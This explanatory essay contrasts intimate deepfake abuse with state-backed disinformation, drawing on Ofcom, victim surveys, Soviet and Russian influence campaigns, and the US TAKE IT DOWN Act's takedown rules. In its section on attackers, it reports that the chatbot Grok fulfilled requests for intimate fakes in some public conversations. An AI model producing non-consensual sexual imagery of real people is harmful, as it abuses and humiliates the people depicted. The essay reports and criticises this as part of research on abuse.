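# Deepfake abuse and state-backed disinformation: why they call for different defences

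## What intimate deepfakes and state influence operations are

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that has been made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and misrepresents a person or event. Many are harmless jokes or film effects. An intimate deepfake, which is a form of sexual abuse, is a nude or sexual deepfake of a real person, made or shared without their consent. Governments also use deepfakes for propaganda. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or does. It is state-backed when a government runs, pays for or directs it, including through contractors and proxies.

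These two problems overlap only partly, although both can involve the same technology. An influence operation may use invented personas, stolen documents and ordinary posts without any deepfakes. Most intimate deepfakes have no political purpose. People make them for sexual gratification, to humiliate someone or to make money.

### Deepfakes and cheaper fakes

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, uses much the same definition of a deepfake in *Deepfake Defences* (2024). Under this definition, a deepfake doesn't have to show a real person. Ofcom's examples include a fake picture of a battlefield and artificial newsreaders that a Chinese state-backed group reportedly created to attack a candidate in Taiwan. A deepfake also doesn't have to fool anyone. A sexual deepfake video of a female politician can damage her reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy even if viewers know it is fake.

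Much deceptive media involves no AI. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for manipulations that need only simple software or none, such as photoshopped pictures, lookalikes, relabelled old footage, and sped-up or slowed-down video. The best-known case is a clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed so that she seemed to slur her words. Paris and Donovan argue from decades of such material that successful deception has never required advanced technology. The 2020 US presidential election offers some support for this, as the Media Manipulation Casebook's entry *Cheap fake* cites reporting by the broadcaster NPR that cheap fakes mostly kept deepfakes out of that race. AI tools have become far easier to use since, so 2020 is a poor guide to what a propagandist would choose now.

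Fakes made with AI and fakes made with Photoshop differ in method rather than in the damage they do. Someone whose face appears on a stranger's naked body has the same problem either way, but a regulator drafting a rule about AI content has to distinguish between them.

### How the tools work

The AI tools use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. The numbers start out random, and training changes them, example by example, until the program's output resembles the examples.

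Early face-swapping programs trained a neural network on many pictures of two people. The network learned to compress each face into a description of its pose and expression, and then to rebuild the face from that description. For each frame of a video, the program rebuilt the second person's face from the description of the first person's face, so the second person appeared to do what the first had done. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, describes a *New York Times* reporter who tried this with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic video. Another early design, the generative adversarial network, pairs two networks. One produces samples, the other estimates how closely they resemble real data, and those estimates are used to train the first network to produce better samples.

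Voice cloning once meant cutting recordings of a speaker into fragments and reassembling them. Newer models learn general patterns of speech from many speakers, then imitate a particular person from a short sample. By 2024, according to Ofcom, some models needed only a few seconds of a person's voice. One safety technology firm said the price of a clone fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars over a single year.

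Editing by prompt is the easiest method for the user, who supplies a picture and describes the change in ordinary words. The model redraws the picture to match and generates whatever the original did not show. A nudification tool is an app, site or AI model feature that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexualised one. It generates a plausible body without revealing anything about the person's real one. Ofcom counted more than 95 such apps in 2024 and stressed that the range of perpetrators had widened. Older tools took technical skill, especially for video, but by then schoolchildren in Britain, the United States and Spain had made nude deepfakes of one another.

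### From a Reddit username to a general term

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who posted pornographic videos in which the faces of female celebrities replaced those of the performers. The username refers to deep learning, a machine-learning method. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the Reddit forum for such videos to 2 November 2017, and the journalist Samantha Cole wrote about the user for *Vice* on 11 December. According to the entry *deepfake* (2026) on the etymology site Wordorigins, Cole was using "deepfake" as a common noun by 24 January 2018, and on 21 February, about ten weeks after her December article, Chesney and Citron warned readers of the national security blog *Lawfare* about deepfakes as a general means of impersonation.

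The practice spread just as fast. Early that January, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Cole that making a convincing fake would stay difficult for a year or two at most. By the end of the month, Cole had counted dozens of people making them. The Reddit forum drew more than 100,000 users before it closed. Celebrities were not the only targets. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron quote a man who wanted a video of his ex-girlfriend and describe another user who had made one of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

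The trade continued after the forum closed. Ofcom cites the campaign group My Image My Choice, which believed there were more than 40 dedicated hosting sites and found 276,149 videos on the most popular ones in 2023, with over four billion views. One possible explanation is displacement, the movement of an activity to other sites or tools after one closes. Another is cheaper tools and new customers, and these counts are not enough to separate the two.

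The security company Home Security Heroes estimated that 98% of deepfake videos online in 2023 were sexual, and that 99% of those targeted women. Ofcom repeats the figure but warns against firm conclusions, because definitions differ between studies, the big platforms publish no counts of deepfakes, and successful deceptions aren't counted until someone exposes them. The uncounted deceptions probably inflate the sexual share, since pornography sites advertise their fakes while propagandists hide theirs. Ofcom still says that intimate deepfakes are among the most common kinds shared online and that their targets are overwhelmingly women. A few of these women are politicians, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Giorgia Meloni, but the sites also feature many actors and musicians. A political motive would make little sense for the private victims, who are classmates, former partners and strangers.

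### State propaganda before AI

State influence operations are much older than intimate deepfakes. Soviet intelligence officers used the term "active measures" for covert work to sway international affairs, such as forging letters and planting news stories. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) includes testimony from two expert witnesses, who estimated that there were more than 10,000 separate disinformation operations during the Cold War, with about 15,000 people working on them at the peak.

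One of the most successful state influence operations concerned AIDS. In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that served as a front for the KGB, the Soviet security service, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, that blamed the disease on US military experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In a September 1985 telegram, the KGB asked Bulgaria's state security service to help spread the story and said the aim was to convince people abroad that AIDS came from a secret American weapons experiment that had gone out of control. East Germany's Stasi joined the campaign under the codename "Denver". In 1986 a brochure making the same claim, with a study by the biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli, circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. The campaign used letters, articles and photocopies.

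Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, who published the documents in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (2019), also show that attribution can remain partly uncertain decades later. Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. The KGB's role is beyond doubt, because its own telegrams record it and Russia's intelligence service acknowledged it in 1992. How far the Stasi steered Segal remains unclear, because 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm disappeared in 1989 and 1990.

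The main modern example of a state influence operation is Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. Special Counsel Robert Mueller described two operations in his report for the Department of Justice (2019). In one, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as American activists on social media. In the other, officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, hacked the accounts and networks of Hillary Clinton's campaign and her party, then released stolen documents through WikiLeaks and invented online personas. An influence operation can use genuine stolen emails and deceive people only about who is releasing them and why.

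The Internet Research Agency relied mostly on the volume of its posts. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The agency spent only about $100,000 over two years on the paid advertisements that early press coverage focused on, while the whole operation cost around $1.25 million a month. The committee found that the agency backed Donald Trump at the Kremlin's direction, which Moscow denied. It based that attribution on the fact that the agency's owner, Yevgeniy Prigozhin, funded and directed it, on his ties to senior Russian officials, and on how closely the agency's work matched Russian interference by other means.

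Most of the content, though, was about race, immigration and gun rights rather than the candidates, and the agency's Instagram activity rose by 238 per cent after Election Day. Much of the campaign had aims other than changing the election result, so it can't be judged by that result alone.

Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have received something from the agency's pages over two years, a figure that Mueller's report for the Department of Justice repeats. This is an upper limit on reach, the number of real people who saw something, because people scroll past much of what a platform puts in front of them. It does not measure effect, which is how their beliefs or behaviour changed because of what they saw.

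All this happened before a Reddit user took the name "deepfakes". Influence operations have since added AI to their older methods. Ofcom cites a Microsoft report that China-affiliated actors were using AI-made fakes on divisive subjects such as American gun violence.

### Two early maps of the field

Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes*, the first thorough attempt to sort the harms, divides them by who suffers. Individuals and organisations suffer exploitation (blackmail, identity theft and fake sex videos) or sabotage, which wrecks their reputations. Society suffers distorted public debate, manipulated elections, lost trust in institutions, deeper social divisions, and damage to public safety, diplomacy, national security and journalism.

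The paper drew on real forums and users for its account of deepfake sex videos, but its account of the harm to society relied mostly on imagined scenes, such as an invented confession on the eve of a vote, and on a prediction that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Its nearest real case was the Russian operation against Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French election, which used stolen and doctored documents, contained no deepfake, and failed.

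They also described the liar's dividend, a harm that requires no fake. It is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake. They argued that it grows as the public learns how good fakes have become, so a campaign to warn people about deepfakes can also help a politician caught on tape.

Their two categories overlap, and the article's opening example falls into both. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone doctored an image of the survivor Emma González so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron count both her probable anguish and the distortion of the gun debate among the harms.

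Ofcom sorted deepfakes by purpose instead, into those that demean, defraud or disinform.

| | Demean | Defraud | Disinform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Discredit, shame, humiliate or abuse | Financial or other harm | Influence opinion |
| Intended target | A known individual | One or more individuals | A group, or society as a whole |
| Intended audience | Few to many | One or many | Many |

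Fraud is a third problem, distinct from sexual abuse and propaganda. In one case, criminals used a deepfake video call to trick a finance worker into transferring £20m to them. The three categories overlap, and Ofcom itself calls them simplistic. A sexual deepfake of a woman journalist demeans her and may also frighten others away from critical reporting. A blackmailer who threatens to publish an intimate deepfake is both abusing and defrauding the victim.

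Neither scheme exactly matches the two problems here. Some demeaning deepfakes are not sexual, and disinforming ones often come from people without government backing. During the 2024 British election, for example, the BBC found a network of accounts on X creating and sharing fake audio of the candidate Wes Streeting. Both schemes also classify only deepfakes, so they leave out the Internet Research Agency's millions of ordinary posts.

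*Deep Fakes* and Ofcom both already considered which remedies would suit which harm. *Deep Fakes* warns that detection software on social media might do nothing for the victim of a fake that only a few people ever see. Ofcom doubted that some forms of labelling would help people whom a deepfake demeans. Labels often draw on provenance data, which is information attached to or hidden in a file that records where it came from and whether AI made it. Hash matching finds copies of a known image by comparing short digital fingerprints, without circulating the image itself, but it can't help until someone has identified the first copy.

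Choosing between such tools requires a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, whom they target, what methods they use and what they count as success. Ofcom's table lists the targets and purposes but leaves out the attacker, who may be a classmate or an intelligence service.

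## How to tell which kind of harm a fake threatens

Five questions are enough to sketch a threat model for almost any fake. Who is acting, and with what resources? Who is the target? Who has to see the fake for it to do damage? Must anyone believe it? When does the damage occur, and can anyone undo it? A school counsellor dealing with a faked nude picture and an election official dealing with a doctored speech will usually give very different answers.

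| | Intimate deepfake | State-backed campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is acting, and with what? | Often someone the victim knows, with a cheap or free tool | A government or its contractors, with staff, a budget and time to try again |
| Who is the target? | The person shown | A public, or a group within it |
| Who has to see it? | A few people who matter to the victim, or only the victim | Usually many people, occasionally a few powerful ones |
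| Must anyone believe it? | No, though belief can make it worse | Usually some people must come to believe, doubt or distrust something |
| When does damage occur, and can anyone undo it? | From the first threat or discovery, and again with new viewers; removal limits it but can't erase it | Often around an event such as a vote; a correction may come too late |

These are typical answers, and most have exceptions. A responder may spend months on the first question, or never answer it. The other four are a better place to start because they depend mostly on what the fake shows and where it is circulating.

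### Attackers and targets

Image-based sexual abuse covers taking, making or sharing real or fake nude or sexual images without consent, and threatening to share them. Most victims know the person responsible. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, found that almost half the perpetrators were current or former partners. This is indirect evidence about deepfakes, because partners have better access than anyone else to real nude photos, whereas a fake requires only an ordinary picture. Partners may therefore make up a smaller share of the people who produce deepfakes.

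The people who make sexual deepfakes of teenagers are often their friends and classmates. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that nearly one in five said they had made sexual AI imagery or knew someone who had. Almost two-thirds of that group said the images involved people they knew personally.

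People who make abusive deepfakes need few resources. Ofcom cites a seller who offered a five-minute deepfake for $65, and some tools are free. Grok, the chatbot built into X, fulfilled requests for intimate fakes in 3.05% of the public image conversations covered by *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). The Internet Research Agency, by contrast, had more than a million dollars a month. An organisation with that much money can replace a closed account the same day and keep going for years.

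Motives also differ. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes Rebecca Umbach and colleagues' study of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. A teenager who thinks he is joking might stop once he learns how he has hurt someone, but an employee paid to stir up a foreign electorate already knows the purpose of the work.

The person in a fake isn't always its target. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released fake audio in which the politician Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss rigging the vote. It damaged Šimečka, but its likely targets were the voters, who were meant to act on it. Ofcom, which describes the case, doesn't attribute it to a government. In an intimate deepfake, the person shown is normally the target.

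### Who has to see it

Ofcom notes that an intimate deepfake can devastate the person it shows even if nobody else ever sees it, and that threatening to spread it may be enough to frighten them or extort money from them. A disinformation campaign, by contrast, has to reach the public to shift public opinion.

This difference helps to explain two sets of figures that seem to conflict. Nearly all the deepfake videos that Home Security Heroes counted online were sexual. But when Ofcom polled the British public in June 2024, 43% of people aged 16 and over believed they had seen a deepfake in the past six months. Of those people, 49% said they had seen one involving a politician or a political event, while only 14% of the adults among them said they had seen a sexual one.

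Respondents may have mistaken real clips for fakes, missed convincing fakes or chosen not to report pornography they had seen. Still, the number of fakes that exist doesn't measure how many people come across them. Propagandists want their work to spread, while many sexual deepfakes stay on specialist sites or in a group chat.

### Whether anyone has to believe it

An ordinary lie works by giving someone a false belief, so exposing it takes away much of its power. An intimate deepfake also shows other people a sexual image of someone without that person's consent, and stamping "FAKE" across the picture doesn't change that. A girl's classmates can laugh at a naked body with her face on it whether or not they think the body is hers, and she still has to sit among them. Common Sense Media describes a school where girls felt humiliated at having to attend classes with the boys who had made such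 images, only one of whom was suspended, and only temporarily.

Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, draws on several philosophers, including Öhman and De Ruiter, who argue that the central wrong is making and circulating the image without consent rather than deceiving viewers. Mahr adds that perpetrators often want to humiliate a woman and show their power over her, and don't much care whether viewers are fooled. Her example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who was targeted in 2018 with a fabricated pornographic video in retaliation for her outspoken activism. Few viewers believed the video, but it set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. One case can't show how often this happens, and Ayyub's was political as well as personal, but it does show that a fake can do serious harm even when few people believe it.

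Opinion surveys support this, although they measure what people condemn rather than what victims suffer. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study whose respondents judged making and posting sexual deepfakes highly harmful even when a label said they were fake. Its own ten-country survey asked people how far they agreed that nobody should get upset if someone made a fake video of them, such as fake porn, without permission. The median answer in every country was "strongly disagree". *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues) surveyed 315 people in the United States and found that they strongly opposed hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, especially sexual ones. *‘It’s still abuse’* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) used short invented scenarios to test how people's judgements varied with who the target was and how someone used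 the image.

Authenticity does have some effect on these judgements. Umbach and colleagues asked people to rate whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing real intimate images scored 0.27 points higher than sharing sexual deepfakes, and secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them.

One objection concerns fakes that nobody shares. Most people don't think a private sexual fantasy wrongs the person in it, so it is unclear why a private picture would. Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma". He answers that the two look comparable only in isolation, and that the picture becomes objectionable against a background of inequality and violence towards women. That is disputable, since fantasies have the same background.

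*'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) draws a more useful distinction between the wrong, which is the act itself, and the harm, which is what follows for the victim. On this view, someone who makes a fake and hides it has already wronged the person it shows, but she may suffer no harm until she finds out. The harm she then suffers doesn't depend on whether the fake fooled anyone.

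A political disinformation campaign has to change what people think. They may believe the fake, lose track of which account of an event is true, or become so wary of fakes that they distrust real recordings, which is the source of the liar's dividend. Changing one person's mind is rarely worth much to a government, so a campaign usually has to reach many people, and even then it can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI-made content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. But people scrolling through a feed often aren't paying attention the way participants in an experiment are.

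### Where the pattern breaks down

Some propaganda is openly artificial and can persuade people without being mistaken for a photograph. A wartime poster that draws the enemy as an ape doesn't deceive anyone about what the enemy looks like. Ofcom cites researchers who found extremist networks spreading AI-made scenes of Judgement Day to promote the belief that an Islamic apocalypse was imminent. A government could use the same method.

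This exception shows that "belief" can mean either believing that a recording is authentic or believing what its maker wants people to think about the world, such as that the apocalypse is near or that the enemy is subhuman. Openly artificial propaganda doesn't need the first kind of belief, but it still has to produce the second, or at least change how people feel about a cause. An intimate deepfake can injure someone without producing either kind of belief.

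Reach is also an imperfect guide to the kind of harm a fake threatens. Ofcom notes that some political deepfakes are meant for select groups rather than everyone. At the extreme, a spy service might play a forged recording to a single foreign minister, hoping to wreck an alliance. The audience would be as small as for many intimate deepfakes, but the forgery would work only if the minister believed it. Fraud can also succeed by deceiving one person, as it did with the finance worker who transferred £20m after a fake video call.

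In deepfake abuse, whether people believe the fake sometimes matters a great deal. Tia, one of the women McGlynn and colleagues interviewed, said the abuse had put her at greater risk of so-called honour-based violence. Several others feared their families finding out more than anything else. If the image is a deepfake, a woman's physical safety could depend on whether her relatives believe her when she says it is fake. A blackmailer may also count on the victim's fear that nobody will believe the image is fake.

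Wider circulation can also worsen the harm. Respondents to the survey by Brigham and colleagues objected even more to sharing deepfakes than to making them. Some of the victims whom Umbach and colleagues surveyed in 2023 said the abuse had not affected them because the images had stayed private. "Nothing came out either on the internet or with my relatives," wrote a young Mexican woman. Belief and reach can both aggravate the harm of an intimate deepfake, but it can injure someone without either, whereas a disinformation campaign that has neither usually fails.

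### How long the damage lasts

Political fakes are often tied to a date, such as an election. The Šimečka audio appeared hours before voting, which left little time to expose it. After an election such a fake usually loses most of its influence, although Ofcom warns that fakes which feed conspiracy theories or long-standing hatreds can keep doing harm. The KGB's story about AIDS, spread without AI, was still reaching new readers three years after it first appeared in print.

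The harm to the victim of an intimate deepfake may have no end date. Ofcom calls the damage lifelong, even if the image is no longer accessible online. The best evidence on how victims experience this comes from McGlynn and colleagues, who interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse between November 2017 and July 2018, 25 each in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They recruited mostly through social media, and partly through support organisations, and asked open-ended questions about what had happened and how it had affected the victims' lives.

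Many participants described a break that divided their lives into before and after, which the researchers call "social rupture". Most also said the harm never stopped. One participant, Maya, said there would never be a day when all the images of her could be deleted. Anna put on weight and changed her hair colour so that people wouldn't recognise her. Stephen checked his phone so often that his work suffered. Participants feared that images would appear or reappear, withdrew from friends and the internet, and felt less free. A threat alone could cause serious harm. Louise, whose abuser had threatened to share images of her, took an overdose, and when interviewed, she still didn't know whether the images would come out.

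These interviews can't show how common such reactions are, because people who responded to an advertisement about the subject may have suffered more than most victims, and 89% of them were women. More importantly for deepfakes, very few participants had been victims of digitally altered images. The researchers found that the form of the abuse didn't determine how badly it affected someone, but with so few cases involving altered images, that is weak evidence that a fake hurts as much as a real photo.

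Some of the harms participants described would also apply to fakes. A fake can resurface just as a real photo can, and its victim can't explain to every future viewer that it is fake. The sense of betrayal might not apply in the same way. Many of the images in the study came from partners or others the victims had trusted, whereas a stranger who alters a profile picture hasn't betrayed that kind of trust.

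### How many people are affected

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the use of AI to make such images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Several large surveys now exist, but their results differ widely, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

One survey produced two very different figures. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries: the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six in Europe. One question was whether, since they turned 18, someone had created an image of them without permission in which "their face and/or body were digitally altered" to show them in a nude or sexual way. Umbach and colleagues (2025) report that 8.0% said yes. The question's wording would include crude Photoshop edits.

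The survey then asked people who reported altered images whether the material included a video and whether that video was a deepfake. In their 2024 paper, Umbach and colleagues count only those who said yes to both. They report that 2.2% of all respondents had been victims, meaning that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake of them. The figure for making alone was 1.2%. Narrowing the definition from "altered image" to "deepfake video" reduced the count by about 85% among the same people. The narrower figure leaves out still images, such as those from nudification tools.

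The newest adult survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, covered image-based abuse involving AI specifically. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had experienced at least one form of such abuse since turning 18. The survey counted making or altering intimate images with AI, sharing them, and threatening to release them. It included still images and covered fewer countries than the survey that found 2.2% three years earlier, which could explain much of the difference. Some real increase is still likely, because the tools have become much easier to use.

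Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported at least one impact on their lives, such as on their health, relationships, work or finances. This is better evidence about deepfakes than the interviews, because every case involved AI and the data came from a general survey rather than from people who volunteered to talk about abuse. But an "impact" could be anything from brief embarrassment to a lost job, and the published summary doesn't separate victims whose viewers believed the image from those whose viewers knew it was fake. Comparing those two groups would be the most direct test of the argument about belief.

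In the 2023 survey, 61.4% of victims of any kind of image-based abuse reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health. This figure isn't comparable with the one from the earlier survey, whose questionnaire had no "no impact" option. Of the 274 people who wrote in a usable answer under "other" in that survey, 74% said they hadn't been affected. One Australian man, for example, described soldiers "having a laugh". Any count of victims therefore includes some people who wouldn't call themselves victims.

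#### Men, women and what each count measures

Men report being victims more often than women do. In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said they had been victims, and in 2023 the figures for altered images were 9.4% and 6.6%. Yet almost all the sexual deepfakes on pornography sites show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that the results differ because blackmailers often threaten men with fake images they never publish, and because many of the women on the sites are actors and musicians, who are unlikely to be in a survey panel. The two methods also count different things, since a singer who appears in a thousand videos adds a thousand to a count of videos but at most one to a survey.

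Women may also be less likely to find out. In their 2025 paper, Umbach and colleagues point out that men sometimes share images of women among themselves without the women's knowledge. In the RMIT survey, women who did know were more likely than men to fear for their safety and to report effects on their mental and physical health. A service that planned from the number of victims alone would underestimate what women need, and one that relied on pornography sites would mostly overlook male victims.

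#### Teenagers

The adult surveys leave out anything that happened before the age of 18, which is a serious gap because many cases come from schools. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed about 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) reports that one in 17 said they had been the target of a deepfake nude, and one in eight said they personally knew someone who had been. The second figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one victim at a school could lead several hundred pupils to answer yes.

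Researchers at Adelaide University surveyed almost 2,000 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia in early 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). At least one in 25 had experienced AI-related sexual abuse online before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. Thorn's figure is higher, even though it covers only victims. Differences in wording, sampling and country could all contribute, and the surveys don't show which matters most. Girls suffered more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were more often the targets when AI was involved. This fits the adult surveys, in which men reported higher rates of AI-made or altered images.

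Some published percentages describe only part of the group surveyed. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, roughly 11% of teenagers had seen AI-made sexual material showing themselves or someone they knew. That figure is still alarming, but Common Sense Media's headline put it at almost a quarter, which was the share among the 44% of teenagers who had seen any AI-made sexual material.

#### What self-reports miss

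The most obvious gap in the figures is victims who don't know they are victims. Someone can make an intimate deepfake for private use or post it in a closed group, and the person in it may never find out. A Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim without knowing it. The researchers also excluded people who weren't sure whether a video of them was a deepfake, and some victims may have declined to take part once they saw the subject. These problems all lower the figures, while broad wording and the counting of jokes that the people pictured didn't mind raise them.

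Official records miss even more cases than surveys do, so a school that has had no complaints may still have victims. In 2023, 30.9% of all victims of image-based abuse had told nobody, and only 38.8% had reported it to the police, an agency or an online platform. In the Australian study, 18.7% of teenage victims of online sexual abuse had told an AI chatbot, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline.

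### An invented example: 30 classmates and 200,000 views

Suppose a boy makes a nude fake of a girl in his class and posts it in a group chat, where 30 classmates see it. He tells them it is fake, and they believe him. In the same week, contractors for a foreign government post a fake clip of a party leader promising to abolish state pensions, and the platform records 200,000 views. Both cases and their numbers are invented.

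Several steps separate a view from a changed mind. Suppose half of the 200,000 views are repeats or come from automated accounts, leaving 100,000 people. If three in four of them scroll on before the part about pensions, 25,000 hear it. If one in ten of those people believes it, there are 2,500 believers. If four in five of the believers already strongly disliked the party leader, the clip may have changed the opinions of 500 people.

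A fake clip with 200,000 views on a platform might change nobody's mind if everyone who hears it recognises it as fake, or tens of thousands of minds if a television channel replays it as genuine on the eve of a close election. The platform's view count would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't measure belief or include television viewers.

The number 30 is just as uninformative on its own. If those 30 pupils are the girl's whole class, everyone she sits with has seen the picture, and she suffers even though they know it's fake. If the 30 viewers were strangers on a foreign forum who didn't know her name, she might never hear about it. The boy would have wronged her either way, but her life at school would be very different.

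Better measurement would not settle which case is worse either. Suppose investigators established that the clip had misled 500 voters and that the girl had stayed away from school for two months. Those harms have no common unit, so ranking them would still take a value judgement. A moderator who sorted reports by views would deal with the clip first and the girl's picture last, although she is already being hurt and a quick response might still stop the picture from spreading beyond the 30 people who have seen it.

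## Getting an intimate deepfake taken down

Quick removal can keep an intimate deepfake from reaching more people, and a platform doesn't have to check whether the picture is genuine first. But the victim has to do most of the work. She saves evidence, reports the image to the platform, registers a digital fingerprint of it so that other platforms can block copies, asks search engines to stop listing it, and complains to a regulator if a platform does nothing. Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

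### Saving evidence

RAINN's *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, a guide from an American organisation that supports victims of sexual violence, puts saving evidence first. The order matters because a successful report gets the post deleted, along with the username and date that the police or a school would want. Useful evidence includes screenshots, the web address and a note of when the victim found the image. The address also helps the platform find the image and remove it.

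To collect this evidence, the victim has to look at the picture again, perhaps many times. In an app where messages disappear, the evidence may be gone before she can save it. If she is under 18, a screenshot may itself be an illegal sexual image of a child, so it is safer to write down the web address and username and leave any copying to the police.

The platform has login records and other evidence that is better than any screenshot, but the victim can't see it. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, point out that victims have to turn to the same company both to gather evidence and to ask for removal.

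### Reporting to the platform before the deadline

Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 victims about reporting intimate images, real or fake, and found the process hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how often reports fail, and the sample may overrepresent bad experiences because people whose reports worked quickly have less to describe.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X. They reported half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringements. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but removed none of the others during the three weeks the researchers monitored them.

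The sample of 25 reports is small, but it is large enough to estimate an upper limit on how often X acted. If X had been acting on a share *p* of nudity reports, the chance of no removals in 25 independent tries would be (1 − *p*)²⁵, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 11%. X was therefore probably acting on fewer than one in nine reports of this kind. A real victim might have kept complaining until somebody looked, which the researchers didn't do. The experiment also covered only one platform, before the new law.

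The most likely explanation is legal liability. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American platform is protected from copyright claims over its users' posts only if it promptly removes infringing material once notified. A platform that ignored a nudity report broke only its own rules. The audit can't prove that this caused the difference, because X may simply have had better software or more staff for copyright. But a company has good reason to assign more staff to reports that could lead to lawsuits if ignored.

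Copyright is a poor substitute for a rule about consent. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so a victim has a plausible claim over a fake made from her selfie but usually none over a fake made from a friend's picture of her. A copyright takedown notice also contains her name and contact details, which the platform may pass on to the person who posted the image.

Reporting forms still varied widely when the new deadline arrived. In *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper for Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, Harlan and Jo (2026) compared the reporting screens and policies of seven major platforms by going through them step by step as a user would. They judged the systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for victims. The study examined the systems' design, so it can't show how many images the platforms removed.

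### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent and separately requires "covered platforms" to remove them on request. These are sites and apps open to the public that mainly host material from their users, including messages, videos, images, games and audio, or that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper with comments under its articles. The law firm ZwillGen warns that the Act might also cover collaboration tools and hosting services, depending on how the regulator reads it.

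A valid request has four parts, all in writing:

- a physical or electronic signature from the person shown, or from someone she has authorised
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

The victim doesn't have to prove that the image is fake, say who made it or show that anyone believed it. The same form works for a stolen photo and for a deepfake. She also doesn't need an account on the platform, according to guidance for businesses from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act.

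The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped copy isn't identical, and the Act doesn't define "known". The law firm Orrick's briefing, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), notes that it is unclear what counts as reasonable effort. The FTC's guidance says without qualification that platforms must find duplicates. It also recommends, but doesn't require, that they give each request a tracking number and use hash matching to keep removed images from coming back. Another law firm's alert, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), says some of what the FTC has asked of platforms goes further than the statute.

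#### Deepfakes the Act may miss

The FTC treats deepfakes as covered by the law's removal requirement, but the wording is open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal part of the law has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the first. Courts usually assume that Congress uses different terms to mean different things, so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove fakes. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which would bring fakes under the removal requirement. That reading looks stronger, and it fits a law whose full name includes the word "deepfakes", but a court would have to settle the matter.

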